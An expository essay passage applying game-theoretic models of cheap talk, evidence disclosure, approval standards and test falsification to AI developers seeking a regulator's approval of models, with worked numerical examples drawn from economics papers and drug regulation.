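Officials often know what a lobbyist or a company wants. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) study senders whose wishes don't depend on the state of the world. When there is one proposal, their model gives the same result as the approval game and talk helps nobody, but talk can help when there are two.

In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Regardless of which is good, the think tank gains 1 if reform 1 passes, 2 if reform 2 passes and 0 if neither does. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if he is at least 75 percent sure it is the good one, so without advice he does nothing.

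If the lawmaker trusted the think tank completely, it would always recommend reform 2. But suppose it recommends reform 2 whenever that is the good one, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is. A recommendation of reform 2 then leaves the lawmaker exactly 75 percent sure that reform 2 is good. He is indifferent between passing it and not, and passes it half the time. Recommending reform 2 gives the think tank an expected payoff of 1 (half of 2), the same as recommending reform 1, which he always passes, so it has no reason to depart from the plan. Lipnowski and Ravid conclude more generally that such a sender gains credibility by making its self-serving messages less informative.

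With commitment, the think tank could make the same recommendations with the same probabilities, and the lawmaker would follow every one. The think tank's average payoff would be 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2, or about 1.67. Under cheap talk it gets only 1, because the lawmaker has to ignore half of the recommendations of reform 2 to keep the think tank from making too many.

A sender with commitment can connect any two points on the graph of his payoff with a straight line, which is how the concave closure arises. Under cheap talk the line must be horizontal, because he would never send a message that gave him a lower payoff than another. He therefore gains from talking only if he can inform the receiver in a way that gives him a higher payoff than silence whichever message he sends. This is impossible in the approval game, because beliefs average to 0.3, so at least one message must leave the regulator's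 belief at 0.3 or below, where she refuses. Lipnowski and Ravid find that with finitely many states and actions, and for almost every prior, a sender who can't get his favourite outcome through cheap talk would gain from commitment.

Biased senders can also make credible comparisons. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) shows that an expert with known motives can communicate across several dimensions. Lipnowski and Ravid give the example of a seller who wants to make a sale but doesn't care which product the buyer chooses, so he can truthfully tell her which is best.

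A developer with two models could do the same. Suppose each is safe with probability 0.3, independently of the other, and the developer values approval of either one equally. It names the safer model, or picks one at random if they are equally safe. The named model is unsafe only if both are, so it is safe with probability 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, and the regulator approves it. She refuses the other, which is safe with probability 0.09. The developer always gets one approval without providing evidence. The regulator gains very little, because the approved model is only slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe. This strategy fails if she knows that one model is unsafe and included only for comparison, because the developer would then name the other whether or not it was safe.

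I would be careful about relying on these equilibria in practice, because they require the sender to be exactly indifferent between messages. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) finds that only some of them remain equilibria when the sender's motives are not perfectly clear. Chung and Harbaugh conclude from an experiment on biased recommendations that knowing an adviser's incentives does not necessarily produce unbiased advice.

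### Penalties for lies found out later

In the approval game, suppose approval is worth 1 to a developer, and a developer that falsely says "safe" expects to pay D, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the lie. If D is above 1, a developer expects to lose more by lying than it gains, so "safe" becomes completely reliable and the regulator approves only the 30 safe models in every 100. But if she catches just one lie in twenty, the fine has to be more than 20 times the value of approval.

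Smaller penalties do much less. Suppose D is 0.5, and the regulator is as likely to catch a lie about a model she refused as about one she approved. In the equilibrium where developers' claims affect her decision, unsafe developers lie three times in seven, and she approves half of the models described as safe. She again approves 30 models in 100, but 15 of them are unsafe. If she can catch lies only about models that reach the market, a D of 0.5 has no effect. Unsafe developers then gain from lying whenever there is any chance of approval, so they all lie and she has to refuse everyone.

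Penalties can also grow with the size of the lie, as in Kartik's (2008) *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, where a sender wants to seem better than he is. Almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so she isn't fooled on average, and a sender who told the truth would seem worse than he is. She can still tell senders in low states apart by their claims, but those near the top run out of higher claims to make and end up saying the same thing. As the penalties increase, reports come close to the truth. Kartik's example is stock analysts whose firms also do underwriting work for the companies they rate. The analysts inflate their recommendations, but rewards for accuracy limit how much.

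The courts may not supply such a penalty. Smith notes that investors who sue over a misleading statement must prove they acted on it and lost money, so an investor who saw through the exaggeration has no case. Liability insurance, which is common, presumably weakens the deterrent further.

Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) point out in *Bayesian Bullshit* that lying requires a shared understanding of what words mean, which cheap-talk models don't have. A regulator would struggle to prove that a developer lied by calling its model "safe". She would have a much better case if the developer had said that the model failed all 50 tasks in a named test when it had completed ten.

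### Reputation

The loss of future trust can deter lying as a fine would. In a model by Olszewski that Blume and colleagues describe, some senders always tell the truth, the others want to seem honest, and the receiver has some information of her own. If this desire to seem honest is strong enough, everyone tells the truth.

Even without that wish, honest developers can make the word "safe" believable for everyone. Suppose a share h of developers always tell the truth and the rest always say "safe". The regulator's probability that a model described as safe really is safe is

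0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − h))

This reaches 0.5 when h is 4/7, or about 57 percent. If at least that share of developers is honest, she approves on their word alone, so the dishonest ones always get approval too.

Concern for reputation can suppress true reports too. If careless evaluators raise more false alarms than careful ones, a careful evaluator with a surprising result may tone it down for fear of looking careless.

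### Admissions of danger

A company seems unlikely to call its own product dangerous unless it is, and the think-tank example supports this assumption. The think tank recommends reform 1, which it likes less, only when reform 1 is good, so the lawmaker can fully believe that recommendation. The argument can work even if the receiver isn't sure how biased the sender is. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the receiver doesn't know whether a sender shares her interests, but senders who do can still reveal sufficiently low states exactly.

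The think tank's admission is believable because a think tank that knew reform 2 was good would have nothing to gain by making it. An admission isn't believable just because it hurts the sender. A purely self-interested sender would never make an admission that only hurt him, and the think tank recommends reform 1 because it expects to earn 1 either way.

An AI developer with an ordinary model may have something to gain by calling it dangerous, because some dangerous abilities are also impressive ones. Suppose one model in five is dangerous and every developer of a dangerous model admits it. A share g of the other developers make the same claim to attract customers or investors. The probability that the claim is true is then

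0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8g)

If g is zero, the claim is certainly true. If g is a quarter, it is as likely to be false as true. If every developer makes it, the probability is 0.2, the same as before anyone spoke. So the common inference holds only if developers of ordinary models gain nothing from seeming powerful. If they do gain, an admission of weakness is easier to believe, such as a developer's statement that its model is behind its rivals'. Even that is doubtful if the developer is also trying to reassure a regulator. (Statements that several audiences hear at once have a theory of their own.)

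Anthropic's claims about Mythos's skill in cybersecurity were therefore weak evidence of danger on their own. Its decision to withhold the model was stronger evidence, because withholding a model means giving up sales, and a developer loses less by doing so if it expects a release to end in disaster than if its product is ordinary. The strength of this evidence depends on how much Anthropic expected to earn from a release and how much business the publicity brought in for its other models.

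## Theory of evidence that can be checked but withheld

A developer that only says its model is "safe" gives the regulator nothing to check. If it hands over the logs of a test the regulator can rerun, it provides verifiable evidence, which a developer can withhold but can't fake. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in a separate paper the same year, showed that under certain conditions withholding such evidence does not benefit the party that holds it.

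### Why silence unravels

Suppose a model's safety level is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The developer knows the level and can either prove it for free or say nothing. The regulator decides how widely to release the model, on a scale of 1 to 5, and matches the release to the safety level she expects. The developer always wants a wider release.

If no developer disclosed anything, the regulator would estimate each one's level at 3. Developers at levels 4 and 5 would do better by proving their level, so they disclose. Only developers at levels 1, 2 and 3 are now silent, so the regulator lowers her estimate of a silent developer to 2. That gives developers at level 3 a reason to disclose. Once they have, the silent ones average 1.5, so those at level 2 disclose as well. Only developers at level 1 are still silent, and the regulator knows this, so she rates any silent developer a 1.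 These rounds are steps in the players' reasoning and take no actual time. The process can't stop earlier, because in any silent group with different levels, the best member is above the group's average and gains by disclosing.

Vague statements unravel in the same way. Milgrom's main example is a salesman who may report that his data lie in some range, as long as the range contains the true values. A developer could likewise choose to prove only that its model is at level 3 or above. If the regulator responded as if the level were 4, developers at level 5 would prove their exact level instead, and then those at level 4 would too. The regulator therefore treats "at least 3" as exactly 3. Milgrom calls this extreme skepticism, and the salesman's best response to it is to disclose everything.

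Suppose the prior probability that a model is safe in the approval game is 0.3, and every developer holds conclusive evidence about its own model. Of every 100 developers, the 30 with safe models prove it. The other 70 can't, and the regulator refuses anyone who offers no proof. She therefore approves 30% of models and makes no mistakes. Developers got no approvals with cheap talk, so they do better here, but the approval rate is only half what they would get with the best test announced in advance.

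Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, names three assumptions behind the argument: everyone knows that the sender has the information, disclosure is free, and the information is verifiable. The five-level example also assumed that the developer could prove its exact level and had room to show all its evidence. It further assumed that the regulator knew the developer wanted a wider release whatever its level, that her response rose with every improvement in her estimate, and that she drew the right conclusion from silence. Laboratory experiments have tested whether people draw that conclusion. Disclosure is also no longer free if rivals learn from it, and a separate theory covers that case.

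### Yes-or-no decisions

When a regulator can only approve or refuse, a developer whose model would be approved anyway gains nothing by proving that it is even safer. Among such developers who stay silent, even those with the safest models therefore have no reason to disclose their evidence. Titova and Zhang (2025) analyze the consequences in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*.

In the opening two-state example, verifiable evidence gets the sender only 30 percent. He can't match the best announced test because that test fails some unsafe models at random, and a sender who already knows his model is unsafe would never choose to send a fail.

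The result changes when safety is a matter of degree. Suppose it can be any number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and the regulator approves a model if she expects its safety to be at least 0.7. If she could observe safety herself, she would approve 30 percent of models. If the developer announced a test that passes every model above 0.4, she would approve the 60 percent that pass, because their average safety is 0.7. The developer can get the same result without announcing a test. If its model is above 0.4, it can prove that and nothing more, and the regulator will approve the model because developers below 0.4 can't prove the same. A developer with a model at 0.9 therefore has no reason to prove more.

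Titova and Zhang show that the sender can always match his commitment payoff in this way when the receiver has two actions and the state varies continuously. With finitely many states, he can get close to it if each state is unlikely enough. They assume that he knows the state, can prove any true statement about it, and wants the same action in every state. Their result implies that the 30 percent in the approval game comes partly from allowing only two kinds of model. If models differed more finely, the developer could use a dividing line instead of a random test.

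In another equilibrium, the regulator assumes that any developer that hasn't proved at least 0.7 is below 0.7, and she approves only 30 percent of developers. There is also an equilibrium for any other cut-off from 0.4 to 0.7. What she learns therefore depends on the standard of proof that developers expect her to require, which the theory doesn't determine.

With more than two actions, the sender can match his commitment payoff only if some best plan satisfies two conditions. The plan must not randomize in any state, and in every state it must give him at least what he would get by proving that state. Titova and Zhang give an example, taken from Gentzkow and Kamenica, in which three actions are worth 0, 1 and 3 to the sender. The receiver takes the second action once her expected value of the state reaches 1/3, and the third once it reaches 2/3. The sender's best plan meets both conditions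 and gets him his favourite action 62.5 percent of the time, compared with a third under full disclosure. But to carry it out, he has to prove that the state is either above about 0.44 or between about 0.17 and 0.23, and prove nothing more. It is hard to imagine a safety evaluation that could do this.

### Senders who may have no evidence

The regulator can treat silence as the worst news only if she knows that the developer has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers withhold even information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. As Gao (2023) summarizes the answer in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, if managers only sometimes have evidence, those with good enough evidence disclose it, and those with worse evidence pass for managers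 who have none.

In the five-level example, suppose that half of the developers can prove their level and the other half don't know their level and have no evidence of it. Of every 100 developers, 50 have no evidence, and their average level is 3. Another 20 can prove that they are at level 1 or 2, but don't. The average among these 70 is 180/70, or about 2.57, so observers assign that level to any developer who stays silent. Developers who can prove level 3 or higher do so, and the unraveling stops there. If 90 percent of developers had evidence, observers would assign silent developers a level of only about 1.71, and only those who could prove they were at level 1 would withhold their evidence.

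The approval game works similarly if the prior is 0.6, so that the regulator approves by default. Let r be the probability that a developer holds conclusive evidence, whether its model is safe or unsafe. Developers with proof of safety show it, and those with proof of danger say nothing. A safe model's developer is then silent only if it has no evidence, while an unsafe model's developer is always silent. After silence, the regulator's probability that the model is safe is

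Pr(safe | silence) = 0.6(1 − r) / (0.6(1 − r) + 0.4)

She approves a silent developer if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.6(1 − r) to be at least 0.4, so r can be at most 1/3. At exactly 1/3, she approves everyone. Out of every 100 developers, 20 prove that their models are safe and 80 say nothing. Of the silent developers, 40 have unsafe models, and about 13 of those 40 know it.

When r is above 1/3, the regulator refuses every silent developer, and the approval rate drops from 100 percent to just over 20 percent. Those refused include about 40 developers whose models are safe but who can't prove it. The limit also depends on how much she trusted developers at the start. At a prior of 0.9, she approves silent developers until r reaches 8/9, so a developer with a good reputation can hide bad results even when she is fairly sure it has run the test.

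The calculation assumes that developers show proof of safety even when silence would get them approved. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Gao and Jiang, 2022) uses an assumption of this kind, which theorists call truth-leaning. A sender discloses everything unless he can do better by holding something back. Without this assumption, developers with proof of safety might also stay silent, and silence could win approval no matter how likely developers were to have evidence.

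Developers without evidence would like to prove that they have none, but usually can't. A developer can produce a log to prove that it ran a test, but it has no document to prove that there are no other logs. Jiang finds the same difficulty in several earlier models, in which unraveling fails when the receiver is unsure how much evidence exists and the sender cannot prove its absence.

Jiang gives the example of hedge funds. New funds often trade with internal money before they accept outside investors, and then publish part of their record. Investors don't know when trading began, so a manager can cut off a bad start. Yet in Jiang's equilibria, managers leave in some of the bad early weeks. If everyone with a poor record published nothing, investors would judge an empty record very harshly, and managers with only slightly poor records would do better to publish them. A report that includes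 some bad news may therefore still be incomplete.

### A duty to publish without a duty to test

Requiring developers to publish every result they have, an obvious remedy for concealment, can backfire when they also decide whether to test. In the model in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), a seller always tests and discloses if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if it is mandatory.

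For example, suppose that in the approval game with a prior of 0.6, the developer doesn't initially know whether its model is safe but can find out with a free, conclusive test. The regulator can't see whether the developer ran the test. Suppose also that the developer values approval with proof of safety slightly more than approval without it, perhaps because some customers pay extra for a proven product.

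If disclosure is voluntary, the developer always tests, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. The regulator knows this, so she reads silence as a failed test and refuses approval. She approves the 60 safe models in every 100 and refuses the 40 unsafe ones.

Now suppose the law requires developers to publish the result of any test they run, and they obey. A developer that tests wins approval 60 percent of the time. If a developer publishes nothing, the regulator knows it didn't test, because it would have had to publish even a bad result. She still thinks the model has a 0.6 probability of being safe, and approves it. So unless the extra value of proof is very large, no developer tests, and she approves all 100 models, including the 40 unsafe ones.

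The result depends on the prior and on the small extra value of proof. At a prior of 0.3, an untested model would be refused, so the developer would test even if it had to publish the result. Without the extra value of proof, the developer would be indifferent to testing under voluntary disclosure, and there would be a second equilibrium in which it didn't test and was approved anyway. When the reward rises in proportion to the receiver's estimate, as a price might, a test with mandatory publication gains the seller nothing on average, because posteriors average to the prior. Any cost of testing would then deter the seller.

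Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, study firms that may be caught and fined for withholding results. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information. They find that the best monitoring policy doesn't necessarily eliminate selective reporting.

Adding a duty to test would solve the problem in the approval game, as long as the test is conclusive. If the developer may choose the test, it can satisfy both duties with a test that is no more informative than a coin toss. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design*, study sellers who choose both the test and whether to disclose its result. They conclude that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market, and that a social planner could improve on the market outcome by raising the standard for a pass.

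A preliminary paper by Lou considers a sender who designs his own tests in secret and must show the results in order, without gaps, up to a point he chooses. In equilibrium, the sender discloses essentially everything he learns, but he can limit what he learns by choosing a test that won't give an answer he would rather not have.

### The best results out of many

Developers run many tests, and a summary has room for only a few. Suppose that each test succeeds with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.2 if it is unsafe, independently of the others. The developer runs N tests and shows one success if it has one. At a prior of 0.3, a regulator who knows N should conclude that

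Pr(safe | success shown) = 0.3(1 − 0.2ᴺ) / (0.3(1 − 0.2ᴺ) + 0.7(1 − 0.8ᴺ))

A naive regulator treats the success as if it came from a single test. Her posterior is 0.63 for any N, so she approves every developer that shows a success.

| Tests run | Chance that an unsafe model has a success to show | Posterior if the regulator knows N | Right decisions per 100, knowing N | Right decisions per 100, naive |
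|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 74 | 74 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 70 | 66 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 70 | 38 |

With ten tests, the naive regulator does much worse than if she had refused every model without looking at the evidence. The informed regulator never gets fewer than 70 right, because she can always refuse every model, but with three or more tests the evidence is useless to her.

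Selection can hurt the developer too. Running a second test raises its approval rate from 38 to 54 percent, even though the regulator knows about both tests. A third test reduces the rate to zero, so the developer would like to prove that it stopped at two.

Showing more results helps, though less than one might expect. Three successes from three tests give a posterior of 0.96. If they are the best three of eleven, the posterior is 0.53, and if they are the best three of twelve, it is 0.49 and she refuses. The developer can blame lack of space for leaving out the other results. If it had room for all twelve, a regulator who knew how many tests were run could count every missing result as a failure.

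Selected evidence can be more useful to an evaluator than random evidence. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) compare an evaluator who sees one random score with one who sees the highest of k scores and knows k. Each score is the true state plus random noise. For example, a researcher might select by giving a new treatment to the healthiest patient in a group. If the noise is normally distributed, selection always helps the evaluator.

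Suppose safe models score one point higher than unsafe ones on average, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. At a prior of 0.3, a regulator who sees one random score decides correctly on about 75 models in 100. If she sees the best of ten scores, she raises her pass mark by about 0.9 points and decides correctly on about 82. She does better because the best of ten normal draws has a standard deviation of only about 0.59, which makes the difference between safe and unsafe models easier to see. The pass/fail calculation doesn't contradict this, because the paper's assumptions exclude noise with only two values.

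How selection affects the evaluator depends heavily on the distribution of the noise. Di Tillio and colleagues find that selection always hurts the evaluator if the noise is exponential. If the noise is uniform, selection helps evaluators who mainly fear wrongful approvals and harms those who mainly fear wrongful refusals. The 2021 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* gives a general condition in terms of the reverse hazard rate, the probability density at a given score divided by the probability of a score no higher than that.

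Even an evaluator who mistakes the better of two scores for a random one is no worse off on average if the noise is symmetric and she is initially indifferent between accepting and rejecting. She accepts more bad cases and rejects fewer good ones, and the two effects cancel. But uncertainty about how many scores the sender chose from tends to hurt her, and a regulator reading a developer's summary would usually not know that number.

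Gao studies this uncertainty for very large datasets, such as the tens of thousands of trials that may go into a drug approval. It is easier to verify that submitted data are real than that they are complete. Even where disclosure is mandatory, the sender largely decides which observations are admissible. In Gao's model, the sender can drop any observations, and the receiver sees how many he submits but not how many he had. The sender does best by making the remaining data look like a complete dataset from a better state.

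Take the same test as before, and suppose that a developer has either 250 or 1,000 results, with equal probability, whether or not its model is safe. (With this many results, chance hardly affects the proportions.) An unsafe model with 1,000 results has 200 successes and 800 failures. If the developer drops 750 of the failures, it is left with 200 successes and 50 failures, which is exactly what a safe model with 250 results would produce. The regulator can't tell the two apart. At a prior of 0.3, her probability that such a model is safe is

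(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.3

The safe developer with 250 results has disclosed everything, yet the regulator is no more confident in its model than she was at the start. A safe developer with 1,000 results can show 800 successes, which no unsafe developer has, so the regulator is certain that its model is safe. An unsafe developer with 250 results has only 50 successes and can't imitate any other developer. Gao finds more generally that selective disclosure benefits senders with a bad state and a lot of data at the expense of senders with a good state and little data.

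These results hold in the receiver's best equilibrium, when her action equals her expected value of the state and the sender wants that action as high as possible. In that equilibrium, only the outcomes that most favour a better state over a worse one matter. The regulator in the example could therefore ask for the number of successes and ignore the failures without losing anything. Doing so wouldn't help the safe developer with 250 results, which needs to convince the regulator that it never had 1,000. As the receiver's uncertainty about the size of the dataset disappears, the equilibrium approaches full information.

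## Theory of informing regulators and legislators

Even when a developer can hide nothing, somebody has to decide when there is enough evidence. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) study a company that pays for research to persuade a regulator. Neither side knows at the start whether the product is good, and every result is public as it arrives.

### Who decides when research stops

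In the approval game, the shared probability that the model is safe starts at 0.3 and moves up or down with each new result. The developer continues its research until the probability either rises to S, where it applies and wins approval, or falls to s, where it gives up because more research would cost more than the remaining chance of approval is worth. The final probability must average 0.3, so the chance of approval is (0.3 − s)/(S − s).

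Suppose first that the developer can apply only once, and the regulator must then approve or refuse. She approves if the probability is at least 0.5, so the developer stops its research as soon as it reaches that level. If research were free and delay harmless, s would be zero and the approval rate would be 60 percent, the same as under the best test announced in advance. The developer doesn't have to commit to its plan in advance to get this result, because at every point it still wants to follow the plan. If research is costly, the developer gives up earlier, which lowers the approval rate.

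If the regulator can send the developer back for more evidence, she prefers to wait at 0.5, because approval is worth nothing to her at that point and the developer pays for the research. The developer expects this and gives up sooner after bad news. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both do better if the regulator can commit to a standard in advance, and that she should set it lower than the one she would later like to apply.

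The table applies their model to the approval game, with no cost of delay. The research cost is set so that a developer facing a standard of 0.5 gives up at 0.1.

| Standard for approval | Developer gives up at | Approvals per 100 | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.72 | 0.17 | 23 | 80 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 14 | 79 |
| 0.90 | Does not start | 0 | 70 |

The best standard for the regulator is about 0.72. Once the evidence reaches that level, she would like to ask for more, since she loses nothing by waiting. But a developer that expected her to keep asking would never begin testing. When tests were free, a stricter regulator got a more informative test, but here the developer runs no test if the standard is 0.9.

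A regulator may do better still by changing the standard over time. Henry and Ottaviani describe a result by McClellan in which the regulator starts with a fixed standard and gradually lowers it after bad news, to keep the company from giving up.

Society's interests may differ from the regulator's. The regulator's commitment leads to the best outcome if research is free and delay harmless. But Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, society does better if the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, because the regulator ignores the cost of research and the company's gain from approval. They count a dollar of company profit as equal to a dollar of benefit to patients, so a legislator who gave profit less weight would side with the regulator more often.

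Henry and Ottaviani find the same three arrangements in the history of American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, companies decided when to sell a drug, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it. After a toxic medicine killed some 106 people, Congress passed a 1938 law requiring companies to submit safety data before marketing, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gradually gained the power to ask for more. Amendments in 1962 let the FDA set standards before research began. A regulator that takes everyone's costs into account may also use such a standard to discourage research. They mention a 2017 report of 1,000 immunotherapy trials under way at once, so many that researchers struggled to find patients.

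The model also works if the company sees the results privately and discloses them later, as long as the regulator knows how long the research lasted. Otherwise, she has to guess how much evidence the company has left out.

### How strict a test has to be

A company that already knows its product doesn't work may still apply and hope for a lucky result. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, treats the strictness of a test as a way to keep such companies from applying. Let α be the test's false-positive rate, the probability that a bad product passes. If the test costs C and approval is worth R, a company with a bad product expects to gain αR − C. It stays away if

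α < C/R

If a test costs $10 million and the prize is $500 million, the limit is 2 percent. At the conventional 5 percent, a bluffing company would expect to receive $25 million from a $10 million test.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, show that the share of approved drugs that work depends on how much approval is worth to the company. In their example, a trial costs $10 million and passes 5 percent of ineffective drugs and 80 percent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million and doesn't apply, so every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million from the same trial, so it applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

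The rule also offers a reason for using a 5 percent test, a statistical habit that is otherwise hard to justify. Tetenov calculates that a regulator who simply weighed wrongful approvals against wrongful refusals would adopt this test only if she considered a wrongful approval 19 times as bad, or 102 times as bad if she also took the size of each mistake into account. He argues that the supply of bad ideas is almost unlimited, so a regulator's first concern should be to avoid attracting them. If she thinks that a fair share of potential applicants have good products, she should be more lenient than C/R, but her best standard approaches C/R as she becomes more pessimistic.

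Bates and colleagues apply the rule to simplified versions of FDA practice, assuming trial costs of $50 million. If the agency requires two successful trials, a placebo has a 0.0625 percent chance of approval, and bluffing pays only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. If it requires one trial at a stricter significance level, the threshold is $10 billion. If one success out of two trials is enough, the threshold falls to about $1 billion, and approval of an ordinary drug can be worth that much. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

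By contrast, *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts the right significance level for an average late-stage drug trial at around 15 percent, much more lenient than common practice. The two results are compatible because a 15 percent level corresponds to a drug that earns less than seven times the cost of its trial, and the most profitable drugs earn far more than that. A single level for all drugs will therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

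Most companies don't know for certain whether their product works. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) finds that a similar rule applies to a company that has only private odds, and that its decision to pay for a trial is evidence in itself. A company will pay C only if its chance of approval is at least C/R. Its chance of having a bad product and getting it approved is at most α. Dividing one by the other gives

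Pr(bad | approved) ≤ αR/C

With C/R at 2 percent, a false-positive rate of 2 percent gives the regulator no guarantee about an approved product from a company that was unsure about it. To be certain that the probability that such an approval is a false positive is at most one in ten, the regulator needs a rate of 0.2 percent.

The deterrent can also fail when a product's profits rise steeply with its quality. In an example from Tetenov, a company thinks its product is harmful with probability 0.9 and excellent with probability 0.1, and an excellent product would earn ten times as much as a merely useless one. The company applies because it has a small chance of a very large profit, and the regulator loses on average.

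### Where tests are cheap

If a safety evaluation cost $100,000 and releasing an AI model were worth $500 million, the rule would allow a false-positive rate of only 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. Even that rate may be too high, because only the money a developer spends solely to get approval deters it from bluffing. A developer that would run the evaluation anyway, for its own engineers, spends almost nothing extra by applying.

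Cheap tests are also more likely to be repeated. At a false-positive rate of 2 percent, 50 attempts give a bad product a 64 percent chance of passing at least once. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026) argues that whether the regulator should correct for this depends on what the attempts cost. If the cost of research rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses tested, no correction is needed, because 50 tests produce 50 times the expected false positives at 50 times the cost. If all the cost is fixed, the regulator should divide the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. AI evaluations are probably closer to the second case, since running an existing test again is much cheaper than building it.

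A regulator could restore the deterrent by taking a deposit that the developer loses if its model fails the test. With a free test, a 5 percent false-positive rate and a $500 million prize, a bluffer expects to gain $25 million without a deposit, so the deposit has to be a little over $26 million to deter it. A small developer with a safe model might not have the money. In Tetenov's extreme version of the idea, if applicants know the quality of their products and better products earn more, the regulator can ignore the data and approve anyone who spends as much as a worthless product would earn.

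She could also start with a smaller prize. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) let an applicant watch its results and stop whenever it likes, which would make an ordinary significance test unreliable. They replace that test with a running score of the evidence, which for a bad product has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching the level a. A reward of r at that level is therefore worth at most r/a in expectation to a bluffer, and these amounts must add up to no more than the entry cost. With an entry cost of $10 million, she could allow $100 million of sales when the score reaches 20 and another $500 million when it reaches 100, since each step accounts for $5 million of that limit. An AI developer could earn a limited release and then a general one in the same way. With an entry cost of $100,000, all these rewards would be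 100 times smaller.

### Tests that the applicant can falsify

The α rule assumes that an applicant with a bad product does not cheat on the test. But Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests, and a developer can train a model on the test's tasks. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask what test a regulator should use if the applicant can secretly alter what the test measures, at a cost that depends on the size of the change.

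Suppose a model's safety is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and the regulator wants to approve models at 0.5 or above. Approval is worth 1 to the developer, and inflating a model's safety score costs 1.25 per unit. If the pass mark is 0.5, raising even the least safe model's score to that level costs 0.625, which is less than approval is worth, so every model passes. If the regulator raises the pass mark to 1, developers inflate the scores of all models above 0.2 to 1. Then 80 of every 100 models pass, including 30 that are below 0.5.

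She can improve on this by sometimes approving models that score below 1. She approves a score t between 0.2 and 0.5 with probability 1.25t − 0.25, and any score from 0.5 up to just below 1 with probability 0.375. A developer at 0.4 then has a 25 percent chance of approval if it reports honestly. Inflating its score to 1 would guarantee approval but cost 0.75, leaving it with the same 0.25, so it has no reason to cheat. A developer at 0.7 still prefers to inflate its score to 1, at a cost of 0.375, and be certain of approval. She therefore approves all 50 acceptable models and only about 6 of the others, compared with 30 before.

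In this example, the developers who cheat are the ones with acceptable models. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the regulator's best tests generally work this way: the pass mark is stricter than the standard she cares about, and applicants below that standard have some chance of approval. They also find that the best test improves if the regulator has a way to detect falsification. An agency might have trouble defending such a scheme publicly because it would have to approve some models it knew were unsafe. It would also need a good estimate of what falsification costs.

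An applicant can distort a trial without inventing data. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, distinguish three ways: running the trial where the treatment works best, putting healthier patients in the treatment group, and reporting only some of the experiments. They cite evidence that researchers held sealed envelopes up to the light to see which treatment the next patient would get. Studies that didn't properly conceal the allocation reported effects 40 percent larger than studies that did.

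In their simple model, a demanding regulator who allows for the distortion loses from the first and third methods but gains from the second, because a researcher who assigns patients using private knowledge of their health can remove some of the noise from the comparison between groups. A more lenient regulator gains when the researcher chooses favourable sites, because a treatment that fails even there is very unlikely to work elsewhere.

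### Persuading a majority

Legislators may support the same bill for incompatible reasons. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows how a politician can exploit this by designing information so that different findings persuade different majorities.

Suppose a bill's effects depend on which of three equally likely states is true. Legislator 1 gains 1 from the bill in state 1 and loses 1 in the other two states. Likewise, legislator 2 gains only in state 2, and legislator 3 only in state 3. Each expects a payoff of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so without further information all three vote no.

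A lobbyist who knows the true state now rules out one of the two false ones at random. If he announces that the state isn't 3, legislators 1 and 2 each give their own state a probability of 1/2. They expect 0 from the bill and, by the usual convention, vote yes. Whatever he announces, two legislators vote yes and the bill passes. Yet each legislator still expects −1/3 before the announcement, because one time in three the lobbyist rules out her state and the other two pass the bill without her. If the gain were 1.1, two legislators would strictly prefer to vote yes after every announcement, and each legislator would still expect to lose 0.3 beforehand.

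Every legislator in this example draws the right conclusion from what she hears. The lobbyist doesn't need evidence. Any announcement passes the bill, so he has no reason to lie, and there is an equilibrium in which the legislators believe him.

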